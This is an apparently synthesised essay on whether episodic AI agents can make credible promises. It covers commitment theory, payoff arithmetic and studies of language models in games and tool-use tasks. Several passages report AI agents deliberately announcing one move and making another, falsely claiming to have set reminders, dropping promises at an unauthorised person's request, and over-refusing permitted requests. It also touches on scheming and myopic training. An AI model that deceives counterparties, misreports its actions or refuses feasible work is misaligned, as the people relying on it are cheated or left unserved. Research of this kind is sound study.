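# How an AI agent that optimises one episode at a time can make promises others can rely on

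## Episodes, promises and what makes a promise credible

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for somebody, such as answering customers, booking rooms, buying and selling, or writing and running code. In doing these tasks, agents make promises, which are statements that the speaker will do, or refrain from, a stated act. A promise is useful to its recipient, the counterparty, only to the extent that it is credible, meaning that a well-informed counterparty has good reason to expect the promisor to keep it.

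A person's promise is credible partly because the person will still be around when it falls due, with a reputation to lose. Many AI agents do not persist like this. The run of the program that makes a promise may end within minutes, and a new run may have to keep it. Training may have given the new run no reason to do so.

### Weights, instances and deployments

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the prompt changes. The prompt is the instructions and other text that the model receives before it replies. An instance is one run of a model with its own context, and it ends with its conversation or task. A popular model may have thousands of instances running at once on identical weights, and none has access to the others' conversations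 unless somebody connects them.

Customers usually deal with a deployment, which is a model together with the prompt, tools, memory and settings under which somebody offers it, rather than with the model's weights alone. The operator is the person or company that runs the deployment and can change any part of it. An operator can fine-tune the model, which changes its weights through further training, or re-prompt it, which changes only its instructions. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A shop that runs its own sales agent is both operator and principal, but if it rents the agent from a software company, it is only the principal.

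Whether an agent can keep a promise depends heavily on how it is deployed. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) describes a deployment by its tools and four other properties: whether the agent can act after its turn is over, schedule later actions, keep memory across sessions, and create obligations for third parties. A plain chatbot has none of these four properties and runs only when the user writes, so it cannot keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. With memory and a scheduler, tomorrow's instance can at least start up and read what today's instance promised, but it also needs a reason to keep the promise. Whether it has one depends on how training counts reward.

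### Optimising one episode at a time

In reinforcement learning the model acts, receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever earned more of it. Somebody has to decide over what stretch of activity to add the rewards up. In the standard set-up, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write out before departing from it, the agent at each step picks the action with the highest expected value of

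r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

Here r₁ is the reward for the present action, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on; γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards; and T is the last step that counts. The episode is the stretch of activity over which the agent's reward is counted. The sum leaves out any reward after step T, however large. An episodic agent chooses what is best within the current episode and gives no weight to later ones.

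Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind take discounting to its extreme by setting γ to zero, so that only the immediate reward counts. They want to stop agents from learning long strategies that collect reward in ways the designers would reject. They prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from now until T, while their short-sighted agent has an incentive to control only those of the present step. By the same reasoning, an agent whose horizon is the end of the episode has no incentive to control anything after it. Such an agent may predict later events well, but it gives them no weight when it chooses. The short horizon makes an agent less likely to scheme, but also harder to do business with.

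The definition does not settle where an episode ends in practice, and the developers' label can mislead. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two kinds of episode. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit that developers call an episode and reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's interaction with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the span over which training actually puts direct pressure on the model to care about consequences. If training lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than those six months but cannot be longer, because no consequence after July influenced an update to the weights.

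In Carlsmith's test case, an agent can each day take +1 for itself or give +10 to the next day's agent, and the developers call a day an episode. An agent that maximised its total over many days would always give, because always giving earns 10 a day and always taking earns 1. Krueger and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with simple agents in 2020. By Carlsmith's account, the most basic policy-gradient methods, which reinforce actions according to the reward that followed them, learned to take the +1, so the incentivized episode for those agents was in fact a day.

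Other methods gave different results. Q-learning, which trains an agent to estimate the value of each action, produced agents that gave almost 90% of the time under some parameter settings, although the algorithm nominally ignored reward from later days. A form of population-based training, in which an outer loop picks the most successful of many agents, also selected for giving. Establishing the length of the incentivized episode therefore requires examining the training process and running tests, because it can't be inferred from the algorithm's name.

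A chatbot or task agent can nonetheless be roughly episodic, for the same reasons Carlsmith gives for the two kinds of episode often coinciding: the reward arrives at the end of the interaction, the environment then resets, and what the model does in one interaction has no obvious way to affect the outcome of another. This holds even though the same weights serve every conversation. Shared weights make instances behave alike, but they do not add one instance's reward to another's total. In the day-by-day dilemma, too, a single learner acted every day, and under policy gradients it still learned to leave its successor nothing.

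Carlsmith points out that training on short-term reward can still produce a model with longer-term goals. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might come to pursue gold coins over all time, because nothing in training penalised the difference. Farquhar and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their method removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the model will behave. A model whose developers have instilled a "character" may do things that its reward never directly encouraged. This could help a counterparty as easily as hurt one, since the character might include keeping one's word. The purely episodic agent is the harder case, and an assurance that works with such an agent does not depend on guesses about character.

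### The parts of a promise

Suppose a buyer pays a seller today, and the seller's agent promises to deliver a report tomorrow. Researchers on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how separate programs interact, have long had a notation for such obligations. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines a commitment as a relation C(x, y, G, p), where x is the debtor, y is the creditor, G is the group whose norms apply and which settles disputes, and p is the condition that discharges the debt. Singh's later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives the example of an eBay seller who must ship goods to a buyer, with eBay as the group that might penalise a seller who fails to ship.

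Tang and colleagues use a version with more practical detail, ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, in which debtor x owes creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless a release ρ intervenes. In the report sale, y is the buyer, α is delivery of the report, φ is payment and δ closes at the end of tomorrow. The debtor x is somewhere on the seller's side, but identifying it exactly is harder than it looks.

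The notation also describes a commitment's life cycle, which *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* lays out as a diagram. Until the buyer pays, the commitment is active but conditional. Payment makes it "detached", meaning the debtor now owes the act outright. Delivery satisfies it. If the buyer never pays, it expires and nobody has a complaint. Singh counts a commitment as violated if it is detached and never discharged, so things can go wrong for the buyer only between payment and delivery.

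The debt can also end without delivery, and it matters who ends it. In Singh's 1999 scheme, the debtor may cancel the debt, subject to the group's policies, while the creditor or the group may release the debtor from it. An earlier version attached a cancellation clause to every commitment. Setting the clause to "false" made the commitment irrevocable, and setting it to "true" let the debtor cancel at will, so a buyer could not rely on it much.

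Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, extend the point to assistants that serve a whole team. On their account, three kinds of people have "standing" to release the agent: the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide the matter, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. Rank alone gives no standing, so a manager cannot waive what the agent owes a subordinate. Current models do not reliably follow this rule. With no policy in place, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped a promise in 83% of runs after a colleague without standing directly told it to. Adding a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel nearly eliminated unauthorised releases in that model.

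"Commitment" has a second, stricter meaning in the study of strategy: an arrangement that makes a promise impossible to break or leaves the promisor worse off for breaking it. A seller's agent that types "I will deliver tomorrow" has created a commitment in Singh's sense, a debt to a named creditor. It may not have created one in the strategic sense, because there may be nothing to stop the seller from defaulting. From here on, "promise" covers the statement and the debt it creates, and "commitment" means only the arrangement that holds the promisor to it.

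### Predictions, intentions and threats

According to the philosopher John Searle, the point of a promise is to take on an obligation to do something. This distinguishes promises from other statements about the future, such as forecasts. An analyst who forecasts that a report will appear tomorrow takes on no obligation, and if it does not appear, the analyst was mistaken but has let nobody down.

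This distinction is less clear when a promise involves probabilities, because an honest promisor often cannot guarantee the outcome. In *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, Durfee and Singh (2015; Satinder Singh, not the Munindar Singh who devised the notation above) consider an agent that promises an analysis within two minutes with a probability of at least 0.95. Earlier work had treated such a figure as a forecast of what the agent's plan would bring about. Durfee and Singh also require the agent to follow a course of action that would, in expectation, meet the promised probability. An agent that does so keeps its promise even if bad luck prevents delivery, but it may break the promise by switching to a more attractive job.

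Unlike a promise, an intention has no creditor, so an agent that plans to write a report may drop the plan without owing anyone an explanation. Singh's later essay distinguishes an agent's "psychological" commitment to its own course of action from a "social" commitment to another party, and argues that the social kind can exist whatever the agent believes or intends. This distinction is useful for language models because one can establish that an agent made a promise, and whether anyone kept it, without first settling whether a model has intentions.

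A threat has the same grammatical form as a promise, but the future act is not to the hearer's benefit. A page on threats from Indiana University cites the description of a threat as "an unwelcome promise" for this reason. Both raise doubt about whether the speaker will go through with something to their own disadvantage when the time comes.

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), one family of theories, including Thomas Scanlon's, holds that a promise binds because the promisor deliberately creates an expectation in someone who wants assurance. Critics reply that this does not adequately distinguish promises from warnings and threats. They also call it circular, because if the obligation depends on the promisee's trust, it cannot be the promisee's reason for trusting. Whether or not this second objection defeats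 the theory, the buyer has the same problem and needs some reason to expect delivery other than the promise itself.

### The report sale in numbers

Suppose the buyer pays 60 today for the report, which is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 40 to produce. Without a sale, both get zero.

| | Buyer | Seller | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 100 − 60 = 40 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 60 |
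| Buyer pays, seller does not deliver | −60 | 60 | 0 |

An honest sale leaves both sides better off. But once the buyer has paid, the seller is 40 better off not delivering, because that saves the production cost.

If p is the chance of delivery, the buyer's expected gain from paying is 40p − 60(1 − p), or 100p − 60. This is zero when p is 0.6, so the buyer should pay only if p is at least 0.6. On average, the buyer loses 10 at p = 0.5 and gains 30 at p = 0.9. A buyer who dislikes risk would want p to be higher than 0.6 before paying.

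Haggling can lower the threshold a little, because the threshold is the price divided by the value of the report. But a seller who means to deliver cannot charge less than the production cost of 40, and even at that price the buyer needs at least a 0.4 chance that the seller will deliver.

The buyer cannot observe p directly. Durfee and Singh note that the recipient of a commitment generally cannot know how likely it is to be fulfilled, because the recipient does not know the promisor's internals. Some of the uncertainty comes from ordinary mishaps, such as a server failing overnight. The rest comes from the promisor's choice whether to keep the promise, and the buyer has to act before that choice is made. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will perform after, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain people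 without some power to compel them.

Hobbes had in mind people who would at least remember the bargain and live with its consequences. With an episodic agent, one instance takes the order today and another has to produce the report tomorrow, in an episode whose reward does not include today's 60. What can raise the chance of delivery to 0.6 or above when the second instance has no stake in the promise?

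## Why an episodic agent's word alone gives no assurance

The seller's promise cannot by itself raise the chance of delivery to 0.6. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The agent does whatever pays best in the current episode.
2. Keeping the promise is costly and falls due in a later episode.
3. Nothing in that later episode's reward depends on the promise.

Writing the report would cost tomorrow's instance 40, and skipping it would cost nothing. The buyer's 60 already counted towards the previous episode's reward, and nothing the instance does now can change that, so it does not write the report. A buyer who works this out puts the chance of delivery at 0 and does not pay. Both sides then miss a sale that would have left them better off.

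Today's instance also loses by this. It could get the 60 if it could commit tomorrow's instance to the job, but it can offer only words. A seller's agent that is certain to default has as much reason to type "I will deliver tomorrow" as one that is certain to deliver.

Economists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that cheap talk can be completely uninformative but can also carry information when the parties' interests are close enough. For example, two agents that need to use the same file format can coordinate by announcing one, because neither gains by announcing one format and using another. In the report sale, the parties' interests diverge as soon as the buyer has paid.

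### Repeat business

People often keep promises because they want the next deal. Suppose the buyer comes back every round until the seller first fails to deliver, and never returns after that. Each honest round earns the seller 20, while defaulting saves the 40 production cost once. If δ is the weight the seller puts on the next round relative to this one, all future trade is worth

20δ + 20δ² + 20δ³ + … = 20δ / (1 − δ)

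The seller does better to deliver if future trade is worth at least 40, which requires δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.8 it is worth 80, so the seller delivers, but at δ = 0.5 it is worth only 20, so the seller takes the money without delivering.

If each round is a separate episode, an episodic agent's δ is 0, so the future trade is worth nothing to it. Promising it more business later doesn't help, because that business is also multiplied by zero. A high discount factor γ doesn't help either, because γ applies only within an episode.

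Longer episodes would bring some future trade into the agent's calculation, but a known end date would still undermine its promises. The seller has no reason to deliver in the final round, so a buyer who foresees this won't pay in that round. The seller then has no future trade to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The company operating the agent may well have a δ above 2/3, but that assurance comes from the company's concern for its reputation rather than from the agent's word.

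One form of repeat business does give an episodic agent a reason to deliver. The buyer waits for yesterday's report before placing today's order, then pays for the new order at once. The instance deciding whether to write the report can now earn 60 within its own episode. If delivery brings a new order with probability c, delivering is worth 60c − 40, so the instance delivers when c is at least 2/3. This works because the buyer has attached a reward to delivery, which makes the third premise false. It doesn't protect a one-off customer, or a regular customer placing what the seller knows is the last order.

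### Putting the promise on record

An operator could also store the promise and show it to tomorrow's instance, which would then know that the buyer has paid and that the report is due tonight. But the record doesn't change the payoffs, which are still −40 for writing the report and 0 for not writing it, so it gives the instance no motive to write the report.

The record might work as an instruction, since developers train models to follow instructions. If training rewarded instances for keeping any promises they found in their context, the third premise would be false for that model, because keeping the promise would earn reward in the episode where it fell due. The assurance would then come from the training, and a counterparty would need to know that the training took place and worked.

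Models also forget promises they have no motive to break. Wei and colleagues found that, with no policy on cancellation in place, Llama dropped a promise nobody had cancelled in 64% of runs, gpt-6-luna in 36%, Qwen3.8-27B in 31% and two other models in 8%. Some of these failures come from a flaw in one type of task, which asked the agent to post a text without supplying it, so some models reasonably asked for the text instead. A buyer still has to allow for forgetting as well as any incentive to default.

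### One-shot games with a promise in view

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep a promise when breaking it may bring them a higher payoff. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the rules and payoffs of six standard games for three to five players. The prompt told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, and the model then chose its move in private. Each game lasted one round, with no penalty for departing from the announcement. The researchers sampled every decision five times and used the most common answer.

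On average across all games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 68.2%. Group size had almost no effect on the rate.

The average mixes very different kinds of breach. In the fishing game, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish between them, leaving everyone with nothing. If the other two have announced four fish each and the model has announced two, the lake will collapse if they all keep their word, so a model that catches only one fish breaks its word to everyone's benefit. On average, models broke their word 72.9% of the time when doing so could benefit them without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would benefit them but hurt the group.

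The closest match to the report sale is the Public Goods game. Each player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. In a group of three, a player gets back only half of each token contributed, so breaking a promise to contribute always leaves that player with more tokens and the others with fewer. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke their announcements in 83% of these scenarios. One announcement in six was to contribute nothing, and a player could not profit by breaking it, so these three models went back on practically every contribution they had supposedly promised.

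Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind each breach for awareness. They conclude that most promise-breaking happens without the model stating that it is breaking a promise. Their published counts support this less firmly than they state it. In 54% of the 20,428 breaches, the model either never mentioned the announcement in its reasoning or mentioned it without acknowledging any departure. Two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, account for much of that total, and without them the share falls to 42%. In another large group of breaches, the models used neutral phrases such as "reconsidering", and whether most models count as unaware depends on how these breaches are classified. The reasoning also sometimes fails to match the action. In one printed example, the model concludes that catching zero fish is best, but its recorded catch is five.

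Two features of the design limit what the 56.6% can show about promises in general. The experimenters assigned the announcements, so no model broke a promise it had chosen to make. Shi and colleagues expect that models which depart from assigned announcements would also depart from their own, but they did not test this. The prompt also told the model to maximise its payout, which comes close to writing the first premise into the instructions. The results are therefore better evidence of how models behave when asked to pursue a payoff than of how they behave by default. However, agents doing business on somebody's behalf are often asked to do this. CoopEval, a benchmark discussed further under escrow and contracts, also found that models defected in one-shot dilemmas without added safeguards.

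### Ten rounds, with promises of the models' own

A companion study by the same group, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removes the first limitation. Models wrote their own announcements and played ten rounds of the same six games in groups of five. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, saw the announcements of the agents before it, made its own public announcement, and then chose its action. After the round, it saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score, which it carried into the next round. The study used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and ran 20 trials for each of 126 combinations of game and group.

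In groups made up of a single model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 10% (fishing) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

Claude got its perfect score in Weakest Link, a game where an agent sacrifices nothing by keeping its word. The group's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so an agent that expects the others to make full effort does best by making full effort too. The second premise fails in this game, and cheap talk works as the theory predicts.

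In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order, although all five would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and in almost every case their private plan had already set out the switch. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so a high rate of broken promises does not by itself mean that anyone was cheated.

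Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of this game and only 6% in the second. Their announcements became more accurate because they largely stopped saying they would order the cheap dish, which they still didn't order. The announcements were no more useful to someone hoping for cooperation, and the agents' payoffs stayed at 2.00 a round, which is what diners earn when all of them order the expensive dish.

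In mixed groups, a counterparty that relied on such announcements earned less than the other agents. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. When it announced first, it earned 0.82 a round on average against their 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 against their 2.62. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, made its position worse. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

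Shi and colleagues warn against treating these rates as estimates for deployed systems, since they come from three models in six games and the private plans may not reflect the computation that produced the choice. These prompts, too, told the models to maximise their outcomes. On the other hand, the set-up gave agents more reason to keep promises than the report sale does. The agents remembered earlier rounds and could lose later payoffs by losing trust, two restraints that separate episodes remove.

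### Do any models keep promises that cost them something?

Training could make the first premise false by giving a model a habit of keeping its word. Many promises fall due in the same episode they are made, as when an agent says it will run the tests before it finishes a coding task. If training rewards the agent for keeping those promises, the habit might extend to promises that fall due after the episode ends, when keeping them earns no reward.

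There is some evidence of behaviour like this. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round of the repeated Public Goods game but only 8% in the last. By then its agents were earning 6.07 each, which implies average contributions of about two tokens out of five. An agent would have earned 0.7 more in that round for each token it withheld, so these agents were mostly keeping promises that reduced their immediate earnings. But the prompts didn't specify how many rounds there would be, so the agents may have been protecting future cooperation.

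Qwen3-30B never went back on an announced contribution even in the one-shot version, where there was no future cooperation to protect. This is the better evidence for a habit, although the habit may be more one of repeating the announced number than of honouring promises. It also stuck to its announcements in Weakest Link when changing them would have helped it and harmed nobody, but it broke most of its announcements in El Farol Bar. Wei and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely dropped a promise but still carried it out in 69% of runs after the person it was owed to had cancelled it. A buyer might welcome such persistence even though it has little to do with what the buyer is owed.

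The most encouraging results come from games with people. In the laboratory experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), most of the 234 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 37. A chat before the first round raised the human players' cooperation rate from 49% to 84%. The model followed the rule it stated in the chat and rarely defected first, although defecting would have earned it 7 more in that round.

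That restraint need not have lowered GPT-5.2's total payoff. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Against a partner who stops cooperating for good after one defection, defecting gains 7 once and loses 13 in every later round, so any player whose δ is at least 7/20, or 0.35, does at least as well by cooperating. The model also opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten when there was no chat, and so no promise to keep. Its behaviour looks more like a general tendency to cooperate in this kind of game than respect for its word. The same model broke nearly all its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma.

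None of these experiments exactly matches the report sale, in which one episode takes the money and a separate one has to deliver the report. They do show that real models are not pure payoff-maximisers, so the chance of delivery may be above 0. A buyer who had tested the seller's exact deployment on similar sales might reasonably put it above 0.6. But that confidence would rest on the test results. Models' behaviour varied between games, which is a reason not to extend that confidence to a different kind of promise.

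### Cooperation between instances

Even an agent that cares only about its own episode might keep promises if its instances could cooperate across time. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay on short-sighted agents, illustrates this with a button that gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. If every instance presses it, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0, so every instance after the first is better off by 9.

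The previous instance has already chosen, so pressing adds 1 to the current instance's reward whatever its predecessor did, and the harm falls on a successor it does not care about. The instance has reason to refrain only if it treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's, which is known as superrationality. Suppose that deciding to refrain, rather than to press, adds x to the probability it assigns to its predecessor having refrained. It then gains 10x in expected reward and gives up the 1 from pressing, so it should refrain if x is more than 0.1.

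This works only if the instances reason alike and know that they do, which may stop being true once the operator re-prompts or fine-tunes the agent. The agent must also use a decision theory that counts its choice as evidence about the past, which it cannot affect. Finally, it needs predecessors, because the first instance to refrain gives up a payoff of 1 and gets nothing in return.

The report sale is harder still. Past deliveries might benefit today's instance by making new customers willing to pay it 60 in advance. Writing the report costs 40, so x would have to exceed 40/60, or 2/3, whereas 0.1 was enough for the button. And if the instance can already see whether today's customers have paid, it learns nothing more about that from its own choice.

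Ordinary training may also work against such cooperation. One commenter on the essay argues that policy-gradient training teaches reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and in the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, provided the training includes similar situations. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver can rely on the traveller to pay after reaching town, when the traveller no longer has any reason to. The report buyer is in much the same position as the driver.

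Selection between whole agents can instead favour cooperation, as population-based training did in the day-by-day dilemma. But Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) regarded this as a fault in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, because they wanted agents with no incentive to shape their future circumstances. They kept moving the agents between copies of the environment so that none stayed to benefit from its own cooperation, and this worked in their simple tests.

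*Open Problems with Myopia* similarly proposes a deliberately "dumb" decision theory for short-sighted agents, under which they would always defect against copies of themselves and could not bind themselves in advance. An agent built this way for safety could not use precommitment to make its promises credible.

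## Who has promised, and whether anything can carry the promise out

When the seller's agent types "I will deliver tomorrow", somebody or something on the seller's side owes the buyer a report. It could be the instance that wrote the sentence, the weights that instance ran on, the deployment the buyer was dealing with, or the operator that runs the deployment. The buyer has no need to tell these apart while the conversation lasts. The difference matters if something changes before the report is due, and four changes are particularly awkward:

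- The operator keeps the same weights but writes a new prompt, telling the agent to work only on new orders.
- The operator puts a different model behind the old product name.
- Two copies of the model receive conflicting instructions, so one promises the buyer sole use of the report while the other offers it to everybody.
- The operator shuts the deployment down.

| Change | Instance | Weights | Deployment | Operator |
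|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Ended | Same | Altered | Same |
| New model, old name | Ended | Replaced | Same in name | Same |
| Conflicting copies | Two promisors | One promisor | One promisor, if both copies belong to it | One promisor |
| Shutdown | Ended | May survive elsewhere | Gone | Normally survives |

### Four candidates for the promisor

The instance is the best candidate for the speaker. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. An instance can act only within its conversation. It can keep a promise like "once you send the file, I'll review it" if the buyer returns to the same chat, but it cannot start work by itself the next morning. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on AI identity, says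 that most companies serving frontier models let users roll a conversation back. A buyer could therefore return to a point before the promise, where the model would have no trace of it. The essay also asks how anyone could hold an AI accountable for failing to follow through. If the promisor is an instance that has ended, nobody can penalise it.

The weights last longer, but they do nothing until somebody runs them, and they contain no record of what any instance promised. The same weights may also serve the seller, the seller's competitors and the buyer's own purchasing agent. If the weights had made the promise, they would owe the report to a buyer they also represent. After a shutdown, they might keep serving other customers for years without anyone writing the report.

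Fine-tuning can change which of these a model says it is, so asking the model doesn't settle the question. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models that an identical deployment was running elsewhere and asked whether it was them. The models said yes in fewer than 1% of responses. Hao and Ho then fine-tuned versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what "I" referred to. Versions trained to identify with their weights said yes in 70% of responses, while versions trained to identify with a single running process never did. A model trained to identify with its weights might treat an earlier instance's promise as its own, but the study did not test promises.

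A deployment can carry a promise from one instance to the next in stored files. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and whose identity is stored entirely outside the model's weights. In each session, software gives the model a document describing Ada's values and voice, along with relevant memories of earlier sessions. The same files could in principle be given to a different model, so replacing the model need not mean losing the promise.

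An agent may stop acting on its files even if they are kept. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports agents that resumed a seemingly normal conversation but identified themselves as the underlying model instead of the persona they had been given. The experiments show that a familiar name and an unbroken chat are weak evidence that the same agent is still at work, but they cover only one model family on one software system, so they do not show how common this is. The agent also depends on its operator to keep the deployment running.

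The operator is still there after all four changes. It can restart the agent, use a different one or pay a person to write the report, and it has assets to lose. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out a persistent AI agent with stable goals. Thick identity is much harder to establish, because agents copy, split and merge, and their goals are not reliably tied to any one model or instance. A buyer who relies on the operator to keep the promise needs only thin identity.

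The operator can still go out of business, or deny that the agent had authority to promise anything. If the seller rents its agent from a software company, the seller, as principal, would ordinarily owe the report, but the software company controls whether the agent can produce it. This doesn't settle whether a court would enforce the promise against either of them.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

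Even an operator that fully intends to deliver may have deployed an agent that cannot. Tang and colleagues call a promise an "empty commitment" if nothing in the agent's tools or running arrangements could carry it out. They distinguish three ways this can happen:

- In a capability failure, the agent has no means of doing the act, as when it promises to email a summary but has no email tool.
- In a temporal failure, the agent will not be running when the promise falls due and cannot schedule itself to start.
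- In an agentive failure, the agent promises that somebody else will act, such as a colleague who will call back, but has no way to assign the job to anyone.

The report sale could fail in any of these ways. The agent might be unable to send files, might not run tomorrow, or might be relying on a human analyst who hasn't been told about the order. These failures don't depend on the agent's motives, and anyone who knows how the agent is configured can spot them as soon as it makes the promise.

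A feasible promise can also go unkept if the agent doesn't arrange to carry it out before its turn ends. Tang and colleagues call a promise "anchored" if the agent calls a suitable tool in the same turn. If an agent with access to a scheduler says "I'll remind you at 9 am", it anchors the promise by creating the reminder in that turn. The reply "Done! Reminder set" is a false claim, rather than an unanchored promise, if the agent never called the tool. The test for anchoring doesn't compare the details of the call with the promise, so a reminder set for the wrong day would still pass.

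The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for things to happen later, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and gave these requests to models in five set-ups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling, memory across conversations, or passing tickets to a human team.

With no tools and no information about when they would run, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters made empty promises in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have completed actions in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, had a failure rate of only 4.4%, mostly because it told users plainly what it couldn't do. But GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies for the whole study, including its own, and the human annotators checked only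 replies from the open-weight models.

The 45.9% is probably too high as well. Human annotators disagreed with about three in ten of the failures the automatic checker flagged in their sample, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 31.5%. The failure rate also varied with the source of the requests. Across the models' two roles, general assistant and customer-support agent, responses failed 52% of the time on requests the researchers wrote from templates, 26% on requests adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12% on those from customer-support data.

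The right tool greatly reduced failures. When asked to deliver something later, the closest match to the report sale, models failed in 47% of responses with no tools and 4% with a scheduler. But a scheduler did not help with promises to send email, nor did memory help with promises to act tomorrow. Models also did not always use the tools they had. Leaving aside replies that mainly asked the user for details, the open-weight models failed to anchor 7.6% of the promises that needed a scheduler call.

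The customer-support agent matters to buyers because it speaks for a company. With no tools, it failed in 30.6% of responses, less often than the general assistant, but it made 27.3% of its promises on behalf of other people, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. Once it could pass tickets to a human team, it stopped making promises for others that nobody could carry out.

### Three ways to reduce empty promises

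Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the open-weight models. The simplest adds a paragraph to the prompt describing when the agent runs and what it can remember. The second, a "capability card", goes further and instructs the model to call the right tool immediately or admit that it can't help. The third runs the automatic checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any reply it flags. Each fix can make a model too cautious, so the researchers also measured over-refusal, which is when a model declines a request it has the tools to fulfil.

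| Fix | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with scheduler | Change in over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 points | −0.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Capability card | −40.6 points | −4.4 points | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 points | −12.5 points | +0.8 points |

With no tools, none of the requests is feasible, so models cannot over-refuse. With a scheduler, the card led models to decline reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting did best on both measures, although over-refusal rose by 5 points in the set-up with memory. This method's results may be inflated, because the same checker selected the replies to rewrite and scored the new versions.

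Rewriting also leaves the agent's tool calls unchanged. If the agent promised a report and never scheduled the work, the buyer gets a more honest reply but still no report. The more honest reply is useful before payment, when the buyer can still spend the money elsewhere.

### Who may cancel the promise

An agent that can carry out a promise may still drop it if it accepts a cancellation from the wrong person. Wei and colleagues tested this in a simulated workplace chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the agent to book a room once an agenda is final, and the agent agrees. Someone later cancels the request. After a short or long run of unrelated messages, the agent learns that the agenda is final.

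The researchers varied who cancelled: Alice, a colleague she had named to decide, another colleague, her manager or a bot. They also varied whether the canceller did so outright, hinted, or passed on what Alice had supposedly said. Six models played the resulting 1,440 episodes, which included versions with and without a policy on who may cancel.

An agent can mistakenly drop a promise because someone with no right to release it from the promise told it to, or mistakenly carry out a promise after someone with that right has released it. The study measured both mistakes because a model that never drops a promise avoids the first but always makes the second.

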